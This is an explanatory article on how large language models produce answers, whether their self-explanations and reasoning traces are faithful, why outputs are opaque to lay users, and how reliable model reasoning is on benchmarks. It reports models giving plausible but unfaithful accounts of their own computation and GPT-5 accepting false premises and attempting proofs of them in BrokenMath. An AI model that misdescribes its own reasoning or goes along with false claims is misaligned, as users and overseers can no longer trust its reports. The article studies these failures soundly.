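# Explaining large language model outputs and judging when to trust their reasoning

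## How a language model produces an answer, and what explaining and trusting it mean

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, homework and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

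A language model writes fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. A reader may want to know both how the model produced an answer and whether the answer is correct, and an explanation that settles one question can leave the other open. Explainable AI, the field that studies such explanations, has no fixed vocabulary. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional usage in which "interpretability" applies to models simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a small decision tree, while "explainability" covers the secondary methods used to account for the outputs of more complex models. Large language models are in the second group, since nobody can read them directly. Other researchers use the two words interchangeably.

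### From prompt to answer

Answering "What is the capital of the state where Dallas is located?" requires two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

Software first cuts the question into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and produces. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so this question has about a dozen. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer. Its attention step lets the numbers at one position draw on those at other positions, so the numbers for "state" can take in information from "Dallas". The model finally gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

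Suppose the answer so far reads "The capital is". The probabilities for the next token might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Possible next token | Probability | Expected draws in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.88 | 88 |
| Houston | 0.05 | 5 |
| Dallas | 0.03 | 3 |
| Texas | 0.02 | 2 |
| all others together | 0.02 | 2 |

The software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, …, the probability of the whole answer is the product *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …, where the bar means "given".

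If a hundred people sent this prompt, about 88 would read "Austin" and about five would read "Houston". Those five couldn't tell from the sentence "The capital is Houston" that the model gives this answer only about one time in twenty.

Developers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "Austin" in the table rises from 88 per cent to more than 99. This makes the output steadier, but it only strengthens whichever token was already ahead. If "Houston" had been ahead, the same setting would have made the error nearly certain. Longer answers involve hundreds of draws, and two runs that differ at an early token can end with different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs for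 identical inputs among the shortcomings of current systems.

### What training contributes

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, an automatic procedure runs through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This gives the model a broad range of information and the ability to use language, including the language people use to explain things.

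Further training then shapes the model for use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike, which makes the model more helpful and agreeable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers use problems whose solutions a program can check, mostly mathematics and code, and reward only the outputs that pass, regardless of how pleasing they are.

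Training on checkable problems also did much to produce reasoning models. Before giving its final answer, a reasoning model writes intermediate text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. It produces the trace by the same loop, one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for calculating the next. Earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger training runs, whereas this method uses more computation when the model answers.

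The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with two responses to a riddle, adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is "dark as night in the morning light", lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without a trace immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line, claiming that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning system first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects two of them, and answers "coffee bean". Some of the reasoning in its trace is unclear, such as the description of a candle being "ground down" as it burns, but its search through alternatives leads to the correct answer. One riddle is little evidence of how often this happens, and the report also notes that reasoning systems can produce irrelevant or repetitive traces.

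### What a user gets to see

A user may see only the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes three other things a user may see: the raw trace, a summary of the trace, and a post-hoc explanation, which a model generates after the answer.

Users of the best-known products mostly cannot see raw traces. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers pay for these tokens, but the company's interface does not return their text. Raw traces are available from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for handling the raw traces of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer raw traces "for the time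 being".

Developers can request a summary of a hosted model's reasoning, but not the original trace. OpenAI recommends the summary for "debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process", according to the reference entry quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. That description is generous, because a summary is new text about the trace. It can leave out a false start or make confused reasoning look orderly, and the reader can't check it against the original.

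A post-hoc explanation is what a user gets by typing "why?" after an answer. The model receives the conversation, with its own answer now part of the input, and generates a likely continuation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the order of events in formulas. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, *z* for a post-hoc explanation and *r* for a trace:

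- post-hoc explanation: the model draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*);
- trace: the model draws *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*), then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

The model writes the explanation *z* after the answer, so *z* cannot have influenced the answer. The trace *r* could have, because the model calculates the answer's probabilities with *r* in its input. Researchers have devised tests to check whether it did in a given case.

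When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply can be further from the original computation than users are likely to suppose. For models released before GPT-5.6, OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning trace by default once a turn is over, so a model asked to explain its previous answer has that answer in its context but not the trace that preceded it. For the GPT-5.6 models, the default is to keep the trace. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered the questions and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations, so V3 could argue for R1's answer but had no way of reporting how R1 had reached it.

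### Four things that "explain this answer" can mean

Someone who asks for an explanation of "Austin" may want to know which parts of the prompt and which steps inside the network caused the model to produce this token and not another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an experiment on this question with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers found internal activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and traced its connection to separate activity that represented Austin being the capital of Texas.

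Or they may want to know what justifies the answer, meaning what supports it however the model produced it. The two facts about Texas would justify "Austin" just as well if the model had memorised it as the reply to this question.

They may also be asking what would have changed the answer. When the Anthropic researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This question is close to the question of causes, and the researchers used interventions of this kind to support their causal claim. A user without access to the network can try a version of this by replacing "Dallas" with "Chicago" in the prompt and seeing whether the answer becomes "Springfield".

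Finally, they may just want to know whether the answer is right. An atlas settles that.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A model might answer "Houston", explain that Houston is the largest city in Texas, and have in fact produced the answer because of the city's size. The user would then know the true cause and have a fair idea of what would have changed the output, but the answer would still be wrong. The system that answered "sugar cube" gave what looked like a line-by-line justification for a wrong answer. Most lay users presumably care in the end about whether an answer is correct, and the other kinds of explanation are useful to them when they help them judge that.

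### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility and faithfulness, and many later papers use its definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

A model can give a valid justification for a correct answer without describing how it produced that answer. Anthropic's researchers found an example when they had Claude add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method justifies the answer, but Claude's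 account left out the two paths the researchers had found. They estimate that their analysis captures only a fraction of the computation, so it can't rule out that the network also does some carrying.

This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do sums by a separate process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues more generally that training makes language models' self-explanations plausible by default, and that most evaluations also reward plausibility. None of the training signals described above directly measures whether an explanation matches the computation.

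Could readers not learn to spot the unfaithful ones? Jacovi and Goldberg think not, and their argument is short: people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure plausibility. The two authors also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for the purpose at hand. (The word has a second sense, too. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, some researchers call an output faithful when it sticks to what the user supplied, as a good summary sticks to its document. Here it always refers to the model's own computation.)

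Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions. Plausibility does not guarantee usefulness, as the sugar cube example shows, and usefulness does not strictly require faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though every explanation is false.

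How much a lay user should care about faithfulness depends on the decision. If the only aim is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, explanations should be measured by their usefulness, and an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it is useful. But some decisions also depend on how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. If the model actually based its prediction on something the law forbids, a convincing false explanation is worse than no explanation.

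### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. This definition combines a belief with an action, which are better kept separate here. Trust is the belief that an answer or a system is reliable, and reliance is acting on an answer, whatever one believes about it. A pharmacist may trust a model's dosage calculation but redo it anyway because an error would be too dangerous. A student with ten minutes left may hand in an answer she suspects is wrong. Predicting reliance from a questionnaire on trust would give the wrong result in both cases.

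Explainable AI was developed to raise trust, which made sense for the systems it first dealt with. Palod and colleagues describe these as expert at a single task and reliable, but opaque to their users. Researchers developed explanations to put the systems' decisions into terms that users could understand. Language models reverse this situation, since they readily produce explanations for anything, but there is no guarantee that their outputs are correct.

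What users need from them is calibrated trust, which is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. An invented example shows the difference between this and simply having more trust. A user reads 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and decides which to accept:

| What the user sees | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Total accepted | Correct judgements (of 100) |
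|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 30 | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| answer with a persuasive explanation | 40 | 35 | 75 | 55 |
| answer with an informative explanation | 40 | 15 | 55 | 75 |

Here, a judgement is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The persuasive explanation raises the number of accepted answers from 55 to 75, and a survey would record a gain in trust. But the user makes no more correct judgements than before and acts on ten more wrong answers. The informative explanation doesn't change how many answers the user accepts, but it leads to 20 more correct judgements because it improves discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

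When Palod and colleagues tested this on people who could not check the answers, they found reasoning traces and one-sided post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative". The harm from such persuasion depends on how often the model is right. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 98 times in 100 will seldom go wrong, and might do worse by second-guessing it. Accepting every answer from the model in the table would mean acting on 50 wrong answers in every 100.

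## Why the outputs are opaque to people without technical training

When chatbot users can't check an answer for themselves, most can't judge it by how the model produced it either. Jenna Burrell gave three reasons in a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, which John Danaher summarised in a blog post, *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016). Owners keep the workings of their systems secret, most people lack the training to follow them, and the systems work in ways that don't match how people understand the world. Burrell wrote years before ChatGPT, but all three reasons apply to language models.

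### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

Danaher says the owner of a system may keep its workings secret to protect a valuable trade secret or to prevent people from gaming the system. Both motives apply to chat products, because a competitor could train its own model on published reasoning traces, and a user who had read the safety instructions could look for ways around them.

Developers usually place written instructions ahead of the user's message, and the user doesn't see them. If a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own brand of paint, the cause may be a sentence in those instructions, and anyone who read it would understand the recommendation. Training data is often secret too. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, note that it was unclear exactly which data Google and OpenAI had used to train the models behind their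 early chatbots, Bard and ChatGPT.

Secrecy should be the easiest of the three to cure, because people create it and people can end it. Danaher suggests repealing the laws that protect it or, where full publication would do harm, appointing auditors to inspect the systems for the public, much as regulators inspect medicines. But publication would help a lay user with some of the hidden material much more than with the rest:

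| What the user can't see | What publication would provide | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| the developer's instructions | ordinary prose | any user |
| the raw reasoning trace | up to tens of thousands of tokens of prose, which may not be faithful | a patient user |
| the training data | more text than anyone could read | researchers with search tools |
| the weights | billions of numbers | specialists, for a fraction of the computation |

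The remedies Danaher discusses for lack of technical training include teaching children to program and training journalists to explain technical matters to the public. Learning to read code helps surprisingly little with a language model. The program that runs a transformer can fit into a few hundred lines. Whatever the model has learned about Texas, for example, is in its weights (also called parameters), not in that code.

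It would be more useful to teach people that the software draws each token at random, which is a reason to ask an important question twice, and that the reply to "why?" is newly generated text, which is a reason not to treat it as a record of how the answer was produced. These lessons correct mistaken ideas about chatbots in general, but users can't learn from them what produced a particular answer.

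Even experts cannot follow a large model's computation step by step, because there are too many steps. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token, a multiplication and an addition. A model that uses 70 billion weights therefore does about 140 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that people cannot feasibly inspect, or even comprehend, a language model's individual units.

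### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed a more general account of opacity while writing about computer simulations. Under his 2009 definition, quoted in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

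Under this definition, opacity depends on the person and the time. The instructions behind the paint recommendation are opaque to the customer until the shop publishes them, but not to the employee who wrote them. The 140 billion operations are opaque to both people because of the limits of human cognition. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls opacity that can be removed "weak" and argues that opacity in general comes in degrees.

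Beisbart objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. The process that answered the question about Dallas could be divided into a few large elements: the model received the question and calculated a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the software then drew "Austin". Anyone can learn those steps, so the process would hardly be opaque. If the elements are instead single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one of them matters.

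Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a version in 2018 that avoids this problem. As Beisbart reads it, a process that is supposed to justify a result is opaque if people can't check its correctness by hand. The whole calculation would take them too long, however they divided it up.

That works well for climate simulations, Beisbart's main example, because scientists choose the equations and a correct calculation shows what follows from them. In a language model, a correct calculation shows only that these weights give these probabilities. A person would need 4,400 years to check the arithmetic behind "Houston" and would find no mistake in it.

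Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits language models better because it allows for partial progress. Researchers who can group billions of operations into a few meaningful steps have made the model less opaque, even if nobody has followed every multiplication.

*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) applies Humphreys' idea to current systems. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to a model's output in real time, and he doubts that they always could afterwards. His main worry is about learning from failure. Investigators of an aeroplane crash can work backwards from the flight recorders and wreckage, but when a language model contributes to a disaster, they may be able to show how its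 output did the damage without being confident which instructions or internal states produced it.

The opacity of language models seems worse for lay users than that of most machines, because often no expert can explain a failure to them. One reader commented that he didn't know how his refrigerator, his phone or an MRI machine worked either. Another replied that what matters is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when the system fails, which seems right. The owner of a broken refrigerator can call someone who will find the fault, but a user who gets a strange answer from a chatbot often can't find anyone to explain it.

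An opaque tool can still be reliable. People read thermometers without knowing how they work, and Humphreys drew a comparison with scientific instruments. A thermometer that was right yesterday will probably be right today, which is enough for most purposes. But a language model answers questions of very different kinds, so its success with one may be weak evidence that it will succeed with the next.

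### What fluent prose hides

Someone who asks a stranger for directions can tell when the stranger is unsure of the way. The stranger may slow down, say "I think", or describe a landmark that isn't there, and the listener then asks somebody else.

A chatbot's reply contains few of these signs. The model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so the words arrive at much the same pace whether the chosen token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.4. A model can also write "I think", but it generates those words the same way as any others, and researchers have to measure whether statements containing them are more likely to be wrong.

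A model's gaps in knowledge are also harder to see than a person's. Someone who knows little about kidney disease will usually misuse the terms or stay vague, but a model trained on a great deal of medical writing can use the terms correctly in a false sentence. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* reports that in March 2023, Google Search gave 1503 as the year Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, while ChatGPT gave 1802. Current models would be unlikely to make this mistake, but someone who didn't know the date could not have told from ChatGPT's answer that it was wrong.

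Some features of chat products also mislead people because they resemble human cues. Heersmink and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's replies appeared bit by bit, almost as if a person were writing them, and that Bard's pause of a few seconds before replying could feel like thinking. Both systems used the word "I". The researchers argue that a chatbot can be easy to use and read while its data and algorithm stay hidden, and that this encourages some users to trust it more than they should. They stress that users differ, and that some may not think of the system as human-like at all.

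People saw minds in things long before chatbots existed. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. It also cites a 2021 study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which students of AI and people without technical training read explanations of an AI system's behaviour. Both groups attributed human-like mental abilities to the system, and did so more strongly when the explanation was in natural language.

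The second result is evidence against the idea that education will correct the misunderstanding. So is the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on the model behind Bard and became convinced that it was conscious. Neither shows how common such beliefs are among people who use chatbots today.

### Predicting success from the answers one has seen

Users who can't see how a model works can still ask it questions, see which answers are right, and form a view of what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function and measure it.

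Their argument begins with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers normally use to test models. A model's score is the share it gets right. Users, however, choose their own questions based on what they think the model can do. If *h*(*x* | *f*) is the probability that a user will put question *x* to model *f*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then the model's performance in use is the sum of *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions. A better model can score lower on this measure if it leads people to ask questions it gets wrong.

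They illustrate this with two models (the numbers are added here). Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user has 100 questions on each of these three subjects. She works out that A can only do arithmetic, asks it just the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. She sees B solve some hard problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it all 300 questions. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so her error rate rises from zero to a third, even though B can do everything A can.

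Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right one does good, both models give her a net gain of 100. If it does twice as much harm, B's net gain falls to zero.

Vafa and colleagues then collected 18,972 examples of people generalising. Respondents on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. After seeing how a model had answered a different question, they could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

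For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and showed respondents more of those. Such programs could predict the changes from the text of the questions, which means that people generalise in consistent ways.

The researchers used these predictions to estimate where people would choose to use different models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. Short interactions had made people overconfident about the largest models.

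This finding describes first impressions, since respondents saw only one answer before revising their estimate. The choices about where to use the models were also simulated. The models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, so overconfidence does less harm. But the same mechanism can occur with any model whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a human's.

More recently, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of its answer to a question helped people predict its answer to an altered version. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the question. They also made people less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

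An explanation can help people predict what a model will do, even when nobody has established that the explanation is faithful. But predicting a model's answer is a different skill from judging whether that answer is right.

### What a good explanation would need

Tim Miller's 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology describes how people explain things to each other. Their explanations are contrastive, meaning that people explain why one thing happened instead of another. "Why Austin?" can mean "why not Houston?" or "why not Dallas?", and the two questions need different answers. People also select one or two causes from many to suit the listener.

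Shvo et al. (2020) give the example of Mary, who has to explain to her housemates why the floor is wet. What she should tell each one depends on what that housemate already believes, and her explanation may fail if she is wrong about this.

Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the listener's picture of the system doesn't conflict with what the system does next. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road. A passenger who hears only that "the car misread a sign" may assume that the software is bad at reading signs, and then be surprised when it reads the next hundred correctly. The researchers propose giving the whole causal story and letting the listener ask about other cases, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

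A chatbot can handle the conversational part of explaining an answer very well. It can say why the answer is Austin and not Houston, keep to two sentences, and start again for a ten-year-old. But its explanation may not reflect what happened inside the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such replies are not explanations at all, because they do not faithfully describe how the model produced its output, and proposes calling them "exoplanations". Sarkar still thinks they are useful for encouraging critical thinking. In reply to this kind of criticism, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people have no access to the mechanism of their own brains either.

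In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) combine two of these requirements. Their definition draws on counterfactual explanations, which identify something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. By their definition, a good explanation must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact it might include. They argue that language model outputs are hard to explain well by this standard.

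The question about Dallas is a useful test because researchers have studied it closely. A user who thinks Houston is the capital of Texas might read "Austin" and ask why.

Telling the user that naming a city in another state would have changed the answer does not address her belief about Houston. She can check this claim herself, but she already knows what she typed.

Another reply is that Austin is the capital of Texas, which is the fact she lacks. This fact explains the output only if the model would have answered differently had the fact been different. If Houston had been the capital, millions of pages would have named Houston, and a model trained on them would almost certainly have answered "Houston". Nobody can test this without retraining the model, but it is a safe assumption for a fact that so many people have written about. It is not a safe assumption for the opening date of a village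 library, because the model might produce the same plausible date whatever the true date was. In that case, the true date would not explain the answer, even if the model happened to give it.

A third reply is a counterfactual about the computation itself. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing Texas with California inside the network changed the output to "Sacramento". A lay user can follow this, but she could not have discovered it herself, and it wouldn't persuade her that the capital of Texas is Austin if she believes it is Houston.

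Mahon and colleagues are largely right about this example. The user already knows the facts she can test, the fact she needs is hard to connect to the output, and the facts about the network can be found only in a laboratory. Their conclusion holds less strongly for well-known facts, where the second reply is informative and very probably a true account of why the model answers as it does. It holds more strongly for a long answer, such as one about a tenancy dispute, which contains dozens of claims that the user might or might not already believe.

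Another weakness of counterfactual explanations is that a single decision usually has many of them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines their use by people who want to challenge a decision, and finds no procedure for producing a single sufficient explanation. Whoever chooses the explanation can choose one that suits them. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, and leave out that a different postcode would have too.

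The paper proposes letting the person affected by the decision ask for several counterfactuals and choose what to vary. Anyone can do this with a chatbot by editing the prompt. But the paper notes that people may not know which evidence to look for. A tenant who has described the dispute only from her own side may never think to ask again from the landlord's.

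## How far the reasoning of current models can be relied on

Language models' best scores on reasoning tests improved greatly during 2026, but a high score doesn't show how reliably a model does longer or more ordinary work.

### Scores on the hardest tests

The research institute Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

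The newer score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch's corrections in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, even though specialists had written them. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. A high score therefore shows that the model reached the right answers, but not whether its reasoning was sound.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them, but the best frontier model scored only 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

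The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzle and manages what stays in its input. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with a standard harness that favours no developer, and treats it as the fair comparison between models. For the higher score, it used context-management features designed by OpenAI. This change raised the score by 37 points, so a published score may describe a set-up quite unlike the chat window where a user types a question.

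### Peak ability and reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only about three hours at an 80 per cent success rate.

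Few people would be happy with an assistant who failed one time in five. METR's method gives a rough estimate of how much shorter tasks would have to be for a model to be more reliable. It fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever task length grows by a constant factor. Shortening tasks from 16 hours to three, a factor of about five, raises the odds from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). If the curve continued, odds of 16:1 (about 94%) would require tasks of about 34 minutes, and odds of 64:1 (about 98%) would require tasks of about six minutes.

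Those last two figures are shaky extrapolations. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a curve fitted to long tasks may not hold for short ones. Most of the tasks also involve software, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model would handle a medical or legal question. Still, there is clearly a wide gap between what this model can sometimes do and what it does dependably.

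### How small errors add up

Some of that gap comes simply from the length of the work. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 50 steps right | All 200 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
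| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A user checking single steps would hardly notice whether a model gets 99 or 99.9 per cent of them right. But in a task that needs 200 correct steps in a row, the less accurate model will usually fail, while the other will usually succeed. This is one reason models can improve suddenly at long tasks after modest gains on short ones, as Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

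A reasoning model can go back and correct its mistakes, however, so its steps are not independent. If it makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but later repairs four out of five of those errors, only 0.2 per cent of steps leave a lasting error. A chain of 50 steps then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent without the repairs.

Dependence between steps can also make a long answer less reliable. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, but the reasoning models they tested did not. If a model misreads the question, every later step may follow correctly from the wrong starting point. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps is therefore not enough to calculate the reliability of a long answer.

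### Do models reason or match patterns?

A model could score well on a reasoning test because it has seen similar questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by turning 100 school word problems from a well-known benchmark into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who understood the method should do equally well on every version, but the models' scores varied from one set of versions to another, and most models did worse than on the original problems.

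In a harder variant, the researchers added a detail that sounded relevant but wasn't. One problem describes a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. It adds that five of the kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but some models subtracted them and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

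Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that chance explained much of the variation in scores between question sets. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will usually score between 84 and 96. They also pointed out that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Both are good objections to relying on the smaller drops, but neither explains the errors on the kiwi problem, where the arithmetic stayed the same and the models used a number they should have ignored.

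*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty researchers can control. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain difficulty the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference.

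Even a model that knows the procedure perfectly should collapse in this way on long puzzles, because every move is another chance to make a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, it would finish the ten-disk puzzle only about 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it would almost never finish. A score of zero on that puzzle therefore doesn't by itself show that the model didn't know the procedure.

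In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving them. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions ran into limits on output length. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages, so output limits explain only part of the difficulty.

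Meyerson and colleagues then solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a small model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their success owes more to engineering than to insight, but it means the collapse is no longer evidence of a fixed limit on what systems built from language models can do.

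All these scores come from models that are now old. The stronger evidence from 2026 comes from problems with no published solution that a model could have memorised. Memorised answers can't easily explain Astra's 62.7 per cent on unfamiliar puzzles or new proofs of open mathematical problems. Models may still solve these problems by combining familiar methods, as people do. What to call this matters less to a user than whether a model's success on test questions carries over to her own question.

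### False premises and reworded questions

Unlike normal test questions, users' questions sometimes rest on a mistake. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered statements from recent competition problems to make them plausible but false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the study, accepted the false statement 29 per cent of the time. Asking for a proof implies that one exists, which a user can avoid by asking whether the statement is true. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the rate for current models may well be lower.

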